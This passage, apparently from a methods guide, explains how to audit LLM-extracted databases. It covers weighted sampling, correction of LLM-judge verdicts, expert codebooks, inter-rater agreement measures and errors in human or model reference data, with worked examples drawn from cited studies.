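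Another four errors came from confusing two scales, for example because "GDS" can also stand for the Geriatric Depression Scale. The remaining three errors were invented scores, which made up 0.5% of the values, with an interval of 0.2–1.5%. An audit large enough to measure overall accuracy within about a percentage point can therefore still leave the rate of invention uncertain by a factor of more than eight.

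## Which records should people check?

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate an error rate, but it turns up few errors when most records are correct. Suppose a database of 1,000 records contains 50 wrong ones. A judge model flags 60 records, of which 30 are wrong, and the other 20 errors are among the 940 it accepted. An expert would find about 3 errors by checking 60 random records and 30 by checking the 60 flagged ones.

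Auditors cannot estimate the database's error rate from the flagged records alone, because half of those records are wrong, compared with 5% of the whole database. An estimate requires every record to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, but here the accepted records had none.

One plan can serve both purposes. The expert checks all 60 flagged records and a random tenth of the rest, which is 94 records. Each of those 94 represents ten records and so gets a weight of 10. If the expert finds 30 errors among the flagged records and 2 among the others, the estimated total is

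30 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 50.

A simple random sample of the same size (154 records) would contain only about 8 errors. The weighted estimate is also slightly more precise, with a margin of error of about 26 errors compared with 32. It is still rough, because one more error among the 94 would add ten to the estimated total.

### Strata and weights

In the previous section's example, 80% of the records were easy (99% correct) and 20% were difficult (50% correct). Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size cut the number of records needed from 149 to 90. With proportional sampling, the plain average of the sample is already a fair estimate.

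An auditor can save more work by oversampling the difficult stratum, where the results vary most. The most efficient sample takes records from each stratum in proportion to

*W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *W* is the stratum's share of the database and *p* is the share of its records that are correct. This gives 0.8 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.080 for the easy stratum and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100 for the difficult one. The auditor then needs only 50 records for the same margin of 5 percentage points, 22 easy and 28 difficult.

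The plain average of this sample would be misleading:

(22 × 0.99 + 28 × 0.5) ÷ 50 ≈ 72%.

Weighting each stratum by its share of the database gives the right answer:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 89.2%.

In practice the auditor has to guess *p* for each stratum in advance. Taking a small sample from a stratum with few errors is also risky, because the 22 easy records would contain no errors about 80% of the time, and the usual formula would then treat the easy stratum as perfect.

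Some audits oversample without applying weights. In *VulKey*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 read fixes for security flaws and extract a repair pattern from each, made up of the type of edit and the piece of code that does the repair. Three of the researchers then checked 100 patterns, with at most five from any one type of weakness. They judged the type of edit correct in 97% of the patterns and the piece of code correct in 93%.

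The cap ensures that rare weaknesses get some attention, but it also underrepresents common ones in the reported percentages. Four common types, such as writing past the end of a buffer, account for 188 of the 435 fixes in the test set (43%) but for at most 20 of the 100 patterns. The paper reports no reweighting. Suppose those four types supplied 20 patterns. Weighted by share of fixes, accuracy in the code field would be about 85% if all seven errors came from those types and about 95% if they all came from the others. Publishing the results for each type would let readers calculate the weighted accuracy without checking more records.

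### Records on which two graders disagree

If two checkers disagree about a record, at least one of them is wrong, so such records are obvious ones to check for mistakes. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (November 2026), bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues chose records this way. Their subject was the chemical recycling of PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted experiments from papers into records with 12 fields, including the catalyst, the temperature and the yield. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the whole paper and accepted or rejected each record.

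The researchers tested this judge on 24 papers for which chemists had listed 295 experiments by hand. Luna produced 296 records from the same papers. A string-matching program also graded these records by pairing each one with the most similar experiment on the list and accepting the pair if the two were close enough. People then checked 112 of the records against the papers.

| Verdicts of the two graders | Records | Checked by people | People agreed with the judge |
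|---|---|---|---|
| They disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both flagged the record | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Both accepted the record | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

The paper gives the other figures, from which the 233 and the 4 follow by subtraction. It reports that people agreed with the judge on 85.7% of the records (96 of 112). That is the rate for the sample, in which difficult records are heavily overrepresented. Records that both graders accepted make up 79% of the 296 but only 44% of the 112. Applying the rate in each stratum to all of its records gives

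(51 × 43/51 + 12 × 4/12 + 233 × 49/49) ÷ 296 = (43 + 4 + 233) ÷ 296 ≈ 94.6%.

The only sampling error comes from the 233 records that both graders accepted, because people checked all the others. If 13 of those 233 were wrong, a random sample of 49 would miss all 13 only about 4% of the time. With 12 wrong, the chance is just over 5%. An auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 12 are wrong and that agreement is at least 268 of 296, or 90.5%. This bound covers only these 296 records, and a different set of papers could give a different result.

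The judge's rejections can be unreliable even when agreement is high. Of the 12 records that both graders flagged, people found 8 to be correct. One reason may be that the judge flags harmless differences in wording. People reviewed 120 of its proposed corrections and found that 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable entry with another, and 4 were wrong.

When the judge and the string-matching program disagreed, people sided with the judge 43 times and with the program 8 times, which bin Javaid and colleagues take as evidence that the judge is the better grader. But the program was at a disadvantage because it had to reject any record with no counterpart on the handmade list, even if the experiment was in the paper and missing from the list. The published counts imply that 34 of the 51 disputed records had no counterpart.

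The researchers advise people to review only the records on which automated graders disagree. In this test, people following that advice would not have read the 12 records that both graders flagged, 4 of which were wrong. They would also miss any error that both graders accept. People found no such errors in their 49 records, but they knew this only because they had also sampled records that both graders accepted.

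The advice is harder to apply to the full database of 3,942 records, because most of its papers have no handmade list and therefore no second grader. The judge accepted 67.5% of those records as written, whereas it must have accepted at least 267 of the 296 test records (90%). The test papers also covered only one of the three recycling methods in the database. The 94.6% may therefore not hold for the full database, and finding out would require a new sample from it.

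### Correcting a judge's labels

Weights can also turn a judge's verdicts into an estimate of the true error rate. The error rates that experts found in GPT-5's comparisons for Lu and colleagues, 9% for mismatches and 1.5% for matches, can correct its count for all 4,560 explanations of code flaws. GPT-5 labelled 2,846 of them (62.4%) as mismatches and 1,714 as matches. The corrected number of flawed explanations is

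2,846 × 0.91 + 1,714 × 0.015 ≈ 2,616,

or 57.4%. Without weights, the 400 explanations that the experts read would suggest a much lower rate. They contain 182 confirmed mismatches and 3 that the judge missed, which is 46%, only because the researchers took equal numbers from two groups of unequal size.

The sample of 400 gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the difference from 62.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. The real margin is probably wider, because the explanations concern only 228 pieces of code, each of which appears 20 times (ten models with two prompts), and the judge may repeat a mistake when the same code reappears.

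### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for combining many model labels with a few human ones, which they call *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far the model's average is off. For a database, let *f* be 1 if the judge accepts a record and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be 1 if an expert finds the record correct and 0 otherwise. With *n* records that the expert has checked and *N* that only the judge has seen, the estimated share of correct records is

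(average of *f* over the *N* records) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* records).

Suppose an expert checks 200 random records from a database of 3,200. The judge accepts 188 of them, and the expert finds 182 correct.

| | Expert: correct | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 179 | 9 | 188 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The judge's acceptance rate is too high by 94% − 91% = 3 points. If it accepts 93% of the other 3,000 records, the estimate is 93% − 3 points = 90%.

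The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*),

which is 3.5 points here, compared with 4.0 for the expert's 200 verdicts alone. The method helps when the judge usually agrees with the expert, because *f* − *Y* is then nearly always zero and varies little.

It works even if the judge is badly biased, but it has conditions:

- The expert's records must be a random sample of the same database. A sample of suspicious records would exaggerate the judge's mistakes, unless the auditor knows the selection probabilities and weights for them.
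- The judge must not have learned from the checked records. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the expert on those 200 records, the correction will be too small.
- The expert must be right, since the method treats human labels as the truth.

A later version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ. The estimate becomes

(average of *Y* over the *n* records) + λ × (average of *f* over the *N* records − average of *f* over the *n* records).

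With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. In the example, the best λ is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 90.3% with a margin of 3.3 points. Without the judge, the expert would have to check about 290 records instead of 200 to reach that margin.

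Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard method is more precise than this version with the best λ. It is also equivalent to weighting by the judge's verdict, as in the correction for code explanations. In the example, the expert found 179 of 188 accepted records correct (95.2%) and 3 of 12 rejected ones (25%). The judge accepted 93.06% of all 3,200 records, so the estimate is

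0.9306 × 0.952 + 0.0694 × 0.25 ≈ 90.3%,

the same as before.

### When the correction goes wrong

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the share of correct records that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong records that it rejects (its specificity):

(acceptance rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the sensitivity is 179 ÷ 182 ≈ 98.4% and the specificity is 9 ÷ 18 = 50%, for an estimate of 88.9%. But the specificity depends on just 18 wrong records. If the judge had rejected 7 or 11 of them instead of 9, the estimate would have been 85.6% or 91.0%. The problem is worse when the database is accurate, since a random sample of it contains few wrong records.

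Chen and colleagues compared the methods on public votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a random 10% of each set. The judges' uncorrected verdicts were sometimes so biased that the 90% confidence intervals based on them never contained the true rate in 1,000 trials. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were almost useless at 76 to 96 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should, but these were still 27 to 30 points wide because each set had fewer than 50 human labels.

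The Rogan–Gladen estimator can be badly wrong when an auditor reuses a judge's error rates for other databases to avoid measuring them again, because those rates can depend on which model the judge is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions and measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading the other. In one biology comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Error rates measured on one extraction model's records may likewise be wrong for another's.

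Very small samples are a problem even for the tuned method, because the auditor has to estimate λ from them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the method can do worse than human labels alone. For data that follow a bell curve, the judge's labels help only if their correlation with the human labels is at least 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 checked records and 0.07 for 200. Yes-or-no labels do not follow a bell curve, so these values are only a guide, but the example's correlation of 0.58 is far above both.

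An auditor can also account for the judge when deciding how many records people should check. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's labels carry no information, so a useless judge does not reduce the number of checks needed. The auditor should not assume the judge is good before testing it.

### Low-confidence records

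Many models can attach a confidence score to each answer, and people can check the answers with the lowest scores first. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) did this in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* while building an answer key for 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, GPT-5 read the protocol and three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models. It then chose or wrote a final answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

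Two experts divided the 40 lowest-confidence items between them and confirmed 35 (87.5%, which the paper gives as 87%). Both experts also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and confirmed all of them. The least confident items make up most of this sample but only a small part of the answer key, so the pooled rate of 59 of 64 (92%) should not be used as an estimate for the whole key.

The 24 random items are the better evidence about the answer key as a whole, but they are too few to establish the researchers' estimate that the key is about as accurate as one two people had made independently. Finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7%. The results also don't firmly show that the confidence scores work. If the scores were meaningless, all 5 errors would still fall among the 40 low-confidence items about 9% of the time.

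### When do better scores help?

Better confidence scores should help people find more errors, but the gain depends on how many errors there are and how much people can review. Lin, Chen and colleagues measured this in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (November 2026). Language models extracted facts from 500 documents that already had a reference list of facts. A program trained on labels from such lists then ranked the extracted facts by how likely they were to be wrong. The researchers simulated an audit of the riskiest 10%, 20% or 30%, using the reference list in place of human reviewers.

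They then improved the ranking by having a second model check whether each document supported the fact. For GPT-4.1's facts, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong fact ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one rose from 87% to 93%.

| Model that extracted the facts | Facts reviewed | Errors found, original ranking | Errors found, improved ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 869 (10%) | 859 | 858 |
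| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,739 (20%) | 1,681 | 1,697 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,608 (30%) | 2,441 | 2,489 |
| GPT-4.1 | 844 (10%) | 831 | 840 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,688 (20%) | 1,655 | 1,681 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,532 (30%) | 2,437 | 2,518 |

In the smallest audits, 98.8% of the Qwen facts and 98.5% of the GPT-4.1 facts chosen by the original ranking were errors. A perfect ranking could have found only 10 more errors for Qwen and 13 more for GPT-4.1. The improved ranking had more room to help in larger audits, where the original ranking included more correct facts.

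These databases had unusually high error rates, with 58% of Qwen's facts and 69% of GPT-4.1's counted as wrong. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts at random until 80% of the remaining facts were correct, the gain at the 10% level rose from −1 to 22 errors for Qwen and from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1. A good ranking therefore matters more when errors are less common, as they are in most of the databases described so far.

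Some of the facts counted as wrong may be correct. Two judge models rated about 21% of Qwen's supposedly wrong facts and 16% of GPT-4.1's as supported by the documents but missing from the reference list. No person checked those ratings.

The study also tested reviewing the names of people and places, since correcting a name once could repair every fact that uses it. It ranked names by their chance of being wrong multiplied by the number of facts that use them. In simulated audits of two new sets of documents, this method left 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more of the original errors in place than reviewing facts one by one.

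The ranking fails because a fact can contain more than one error. If a compound's name has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the temperature is also wrong whenever the name is, correcting the name alone would never produce a correct record. Checking a name with a 40% chance of being wrong is a better use of the auditor's time if the record has no other errors. When Lin and colleagues counted a correction only if the rest of the fact was likely to be right, the audits left 1.2 to 1.8 points fewer errors than reviewing facts one by one.

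## How should experts judge a record?

Two experts can compare the same record with the same source and disagree about whether it is correct. One may accept a drug dose that a medical note only implies, while the other rejects it. The result of an audit therefore depends on the experts' rules as well as on the records. A careful audit has seven steps:

1. Freeze the extraction system.
2. Decide what to count (fields, records or documents) and which questions the experts will answer.
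3. Write a codebook, a set of rules for judging, while working through a small pilot set.
4. Have at least two experts judge some of the same records independently.
5. Measure how often they agree.
6. Settle the disagreements.
7. Publish the errors by type.

The audit of MIMIC-Note-Extract, the tables that Schwethelm and colleagues made from hospital discharge summaries, shows how these steps work and what happens when one is missing. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the original text in ten sections, such as allergies and medications. They reviewed 171 patient cases per section. One doctor judged 121, and two doctors independently judged the other 50. They made 13,744 decisions about single items, and accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% across the sections.

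### What does the accuracy describe?

Schwethelm and colleagues froze their system before the final review and did not correct the records that the doctors checked. Correcting them would have made the sample better than the rest of the database. For the same reason, an auditor who changes the prompt after seeing the errors needs a new sample.

The doctors did not review entries that fixed rules had produced. In the allergies section, rules handled 99.1% of cases and a language model handled the rest. The reviewed cases contained nearly seven allergy items each, compared with about two per admission in the whole database. The 99.8% accuracy for allergies therefore probably describes the few complicated cases that went to the model.

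The unit matters even more. The researchers report accuracy above 92%, which holds for items in every section but not for whole cases.

| Section | Items correct | Cases wholly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Test results | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| Allergies | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Test results have the lowest accuracy per item, but past medical history has the lowest accuracy per case because a typical history contains about a dozen items.

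Neither the share of wrong values nor the share of records with errors shows whether the errors are concentrated in one field. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* checked 372 values in 31 model-drafted records and found 19 wrong values (5.1%), each in a different record (61% of records). All 19 were in the field for where a dataset came from. The system had entered "mixed" by default, although the papers described 15 of the datasets as human-made and 4 as AI-generated. Reporting results for each field would show readers that a single correction could repair every faulty record.

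If a record contains both a value and a reason for it, the experts should judge each separately.

### Writing the codebook

Lu and colleagues wrote their codebook while sorting explanations of code flaws. Two researchers worked through 40 explanations together to agree on guidelines, then coded the other 360 independently. They left out the first 40 when they measured agreement, because people who have just discussed an example will agree about it.

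The doctors who reviewed the discharge summaries could approve an item or give it one of six labels.

| Label | Example | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note lists insulin, but the extracted medication list does not | 231 |
| Wrong attribute | The record turns a single dose of furosemide into a daily one | 157 |
| Altered meaning | The record gives a quantity in brackets, 1,250 mg, as the dose of a calcium supplement | 42 |
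| Fabrication | The note says "Stents x2", and the record says coronary artery stents | 14 |
| Wrong boundaries | The extracted passage stops before the mention of a suspected bowel obstruction | 10 |
| Ambiguous | The note says "40-80 mg" without separating the strength of the drug from the dose | 992 |

The stents may well have been in the coronary arteries, but that isn't in the note. Without a rule about plausible additions, one doctor might approve that item and another might call it a fabrication.

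The doctors used "ambiguous" more than twice as often as all the error labels combined, and 939 of the 992 ambiguous items were in the two medication sections. When a note omitted a drug's strength, one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" while the others approved the item. The researchers excluded ambiguous items from the accuracy figures, which gives 97.2% for discharge medications. That figure would be about 74% if ambiguous items counted as wrong and about 98% if they counted as correct. A written rule about missing strengths would have removed most of this uncertainty.

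Experts also need a rule for partly correct answers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic research, and most of the problems were answers that lacked a minor detail, such as the range that went with an average. An auditor could count these answers as right, as wrong or as a separate category.

People with different training also notice different errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists and a model developer described the errors in a model's answers about scientific papers. Of their 49 different descriptions, 20 came from both groups, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For one answer about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted that crucial information was missing, while the scientist could identify it as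 the main early test, which had taught the team most of what it needed to improve the array. A codebook should therefore draw on both subject experts and people who know how the extraction system fails.

### Should experts see the model's answer?

The doctors saw each extracted item next to the original text. The alternative is blind review, in which experts derive their own answer from the source and then compare it with the model's.

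Lu and colleagues used blind review to check the reference explanations that GPT-5 had written for real software flaws. Two researchers worked out the causes of 100 randomly chosen flaws from the code, the repairs and the developers' discussions, without seeing GPT-5's explanations. Their causes agreed with GPT-5's in all 100 cases, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3%. This estimate applies only to flaws for which GPT-5 had judged the evidence sufficient. The researchers and GPT-5 also both saw the repairs, which make the causes much easier to find.

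Blind review is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

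Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a number with a sentence, so the effect may be smaller in extraction. The same caution applies to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Suggestions from a model made the annotators more confident, but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model then scored much higher against those labels than against labels people had chosen without help.

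Studies of extraction itself are more favourable to AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction by a Claude model, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 medical studies.

| Result | Model, then a person | People only |
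|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Assistance also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a smaller test in which two medical researchers were 85% accurate when they could see a model's output and 80% accurate when they couldn't. With the output, they took 83 seconds per task instead of 114. Because only two people took part, the difference in accuracy may not hold for others.

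These results do not show which design an audit should use, because producing good records and measuring the error rate are different tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 extracted records are wrong, and an expert who sees the model's answers notices 30 of them. After correction, 98% of the records are right, which is good for the database. As an audit, however, the same review would give an error rate of 3% instead of 5%.

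Gartlehner and colleagues found that 9.0% of the items were still wrong after a person had checked the model's work, mostly because data were missing.

An auditor can measure anchoring by planting errors in a side-by-side review and counting how many the experts accept. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) used this design for extraction. Paid online participants compared emissions figures from tables in company reports with values they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had altered some of the values to imitate four kinds of error that language models had made in earlier work.

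Blind review also has weaknesses, because people working alone overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 short texts for what they revealed about the writer, such as being vegetarian. An expert later reviewed the texts on which the annotators and a language model disagreed. In these texts, the labels the annotators had applied were usually right (precision above 90% for eight of the nine labels), but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged (recall of about 50%). Recall across all the texts was probably higher, because the expert's sample concentrated on disagreements.

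One compromise, used in *WhoSaidIt*, is to show experts the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) follows the same order for a whole dataset. People extracted every comparison from the papers, then GPT-4 checked their entries, and a person reviewed each disagreement.

In *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, Spencer (2026) had two raters list the psychological themes in 40 logs from simulated Mars missions before they judged a model's list of 19 themes. Eleven of the model's themes matched the raters' list directly, five matched partly and three, including fatigue, did not match. The raters had read only 40 of 2,521 logs, so the lack of a match does not prove that the model invented a theme. To check, an auditor would have to read the passages that the model gave as evidence.

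Side-by-side review is still quicker, so the experts could review most of the sample with the model's answers in view and a random part of it blind. If the blind part shows a clearly higher error rate, the side-by-side rate is too low. With any design, the model should supply a quotation or page reference for every value, as *GUEST* (2026) recommends in its guidelines for using AI in literature reviews.

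### Errors that experts overlook

Even an expert who knows the source well can miss an error if not asked to look for it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested this with ten scientists who had not helped develop the study's list of error types. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them, which an AI system answered. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of questions about specific types of error.

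In the free reading, only one scientist noticed made-up citation details, such as false authors or journal names, and did so because the system had got their own name wrong. With the list, eight scientists found such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The list made little difference for errors of substance. All ten scientists had already noticed that the system misinterpreted their papers, and the list led to no further reports of this.

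The experiment had no group that read the answers twice without a list, so part of the gain may come from the second reading. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an old model that probably invented more citations than a current one would. But the readers had written the papers themselves, and an auditor checking records from other people's papers would be less likely to spot a false detail by chance.

A list can also narrow what people look for. In their free comments, the scientists reported three kinds of hallucination that the list lacked: invented equations, invented technical properties and false statements about outside knowledge. For example, one system answer explained a diffractive optic partly by reflection and absorption, though such a device works by diffraction. It makes sense to have experts read a record freely before going through the list, and to add new types of error to it as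 they appear. A program can take over some routine checks, such as whether a cited page exists, since Martin-Boyle and colleagues found a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article.

### Measuring agreement

If nearly all records are correct, two experts who accept almost everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the source carefully. Statisticians therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

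(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use it but calculate the agreement expected by chance differently. The two judge models' verdicts on 500 superconductor records can serve as an example because the arithmetic is the same for people.

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects | Total |
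|---|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 453 | 14 | 467 |
| First judge rejects | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 459 | 41 | 500 |

The raw agreement is 96%.

Kappa's expected agreement is what two judges would reach if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own acceptance rate. The first judge accepted 93.4% and the second 91.8%, so the expected agreement is

0.934 × 0.918 + 0.066 × 0.082 ≈ 0.863,

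and kappa is (0.96 − 0.863) ÷ (1 − 0.863) ≈ 0.71.

AC1 assumes that judges guess only on difficult records, and that such records are rare when nearly all verdicts are the same. If *π* is the average acceptance rate, here 92.6%, the expected agreement is

2 × *π* × (1 − *π*) = 2 × 0.926 × 0.074 ≈ 0.137,

and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.137) ÷ (1 − 0.137) ≈ 0.95.

The next table keeps the number of disagreements at 20 and changes only how many records both judges reject. The first and last rows are invented examples, with ten disagreements in each direction.

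| Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 240 | 20 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 453 | 27 | 20 | 96% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 480 | 0 | 20 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |

In the last row, each judge rejects ten records, and they never reject the same one. They agree on 96% of the records, and AC1 is close to perfect, but kappa is slightly below zero. An audit exists to find wrong records, and these judges have not agreed on any, so the low kappa makes sense even though people often call it a paradox.

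A simple measure to add is agreement on rejections, which is twice the number of records both judges rejected, divided by the two judges' total rejections. For the superconductor records it is 2 × 27 ÷ (33 + 41) ≈ 73%, and in the last row it is 0%. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate any of these measures.

Schwethelm and colleagues reported AC1 because most of their items were correct, which inflates raw agreement. AC1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.998 across the ten sections. For past medical history, AC1 was 0.90 and raw agreement on items was 90.4%.

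Those figures don't rule out a serious problem. About 5.1% of all verdicts on past medical history reported an error. If the cases that two doctors judged were typical, the two together made about 10.2 error reports per 100 items. They disagreed on 9.6 of those items, and every disagreement includes at least one error report, so both doctors reported an error on at most 0.6 items. For physical examination, the same calculation gives at most 0.9 in 100.

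By this estimate, the doctors hardly ever found the same errors, and kappa would be close to zero. The estimate is rough because the cases that two doctors judged may have contained more errors than the others, so the doctors could have found more of the same ones. The counts of verdicts for those cases would show how often the doctors agreed.

### Settling disputes and publishing errors

Such disagreements can change the result. In past medical history, about 90% of the items were correct if every error that either doctor reported was real, but more than 99% were correct if only the errors that both reported were real. Schwethelm and colleagues counted a disagreement as half an error, which gives a value in between but does not show which doctor was right.

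Lu and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior researcher deciding the hardest cases. Before discussion, kappa was 0.85 for the 360 explanations. They had more trouble with 94 flaws for which GPT-5 had found the evidence insufficient or contradictory. Two researchers judged these independently (kappa 0.76), and a third broke ties. They could establish the cause of 14 and dropped the other 80. Dropping unclear cases is reasonable when building a reference, but it leaves an easier set, so a model may score better on that set than it would in practice.

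Experts who settle disagreements between two extractions should check the source without knowing which answer came from the model. Gartlehner and colleagues hid this from their adjudicators. According to training slides from Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, the adjudicators looked up the journal articles wherever the two extractions differed. The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the items. If the adjudicators accepted those items without checking them, any mistake the two methods shared would count as correct.

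The published results should include the codebook, error counts by type within each section, and the number of unclear cases. They should also state how the auditor counted errors that two experts reported. The error totals for the discharge summaries, for example, count such an error twice. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* stores in each record how the researchers verified it, so a user can select only the records that a person checked directly against the paper.

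### When the reference is wrong

Many audits save time by comparing the model's records with an existing database that people filled in. Where the database is wrong and the model is right, the comparison counts an error against the model. If 7.5% of the database's values are wrong, a perfect model would score 92.5%, and a model that repeated the human mistakes would score higher.

The 7.5% comes from *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to extract up to 61 values per patient from notes on prostate cancer treatment. A medical physicist rechecked the routine database entries for the ten test patients and corrected about 7.5% of them, mostly dates. Ten patients are too few for a precise rate, but the corrections kept these mistakes from affecting the model's test score.

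Among the 90 patients used to develop the prompts, the researchers looked at 24 cases where the database had no date for an assessment of the patient's general condition but the model supplied one. The notes contained a date in 23 of these cases. The paper credits the model with finding all 23, but its table shows that the model gave the right date in only 14. A blank in the database therefore doesn't prove that the model invented the date, and even when the note contains a date, the model may have given the wrong one.

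Errors in the human reference are less common in some projects. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 3.25% of the fields in one review and 1.16% in another. Human references can be far less accurate on difficult tasks. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 places where paid annotators, who had passed a qualification test, had marked an error in a text. They judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct.

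A reference can also contain mistakes made by an older model. MedCalc-Bench is a public test in which models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and programs used them to compute the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports several kinds of error in these answers. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

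Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of the 1,047 test questions without showing it the original answer. They accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or in some cases if three agreed and another came close. This produced new answers for 887 questions. For 286 questions, or 27.3% of the whole test, the new answer conflicted with the original.

Three doctors then recalculated 50 of the scores, in most cases without seeing either answer. Their scores matched the new answers 37 times (74%) and the original answers 10 times (20%). These rates do not apply to the whole test, because the researchers chose the 50 from the questions where the original and new answers differed most. They show that many of the original answers were wrong and that the new ones still need checking. Only one doctor calculated each score, so nobody knows how often two doctors would have agreed.

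Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Part of that gain could come from mistakes these models share with Gemini, since doctors had checked only 50 of the 887 answers.

The errors also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, one to match the original answers and one to match the new ones. Late in training, the first copy's answers matched the doctors' on 38.4% of the 50 questions, and the second copy's on 51.9%.

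## How are missing facts counted and found errors repaired?

An omitted fact has no record to sample, so auditors have to return to the sources to measure recall. The codebook must also state which facts count, since recall has no meaning without a definite total. *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs* reports on six articles whose authors judged terms that models had proposed for their papers. It did not measure recall, partly because the number of terms that could describe a paper has no clear upper limit.

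### Reading whole sources

The most direct method is to draw documents at random, have people list every fact the schema asks for, and compare the lists with the records. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, describe the same design for counting cases of disease. A cancer registry in Georgia already had reports of some breast cancer recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to look for others. One of the estimates the researchers discuss is

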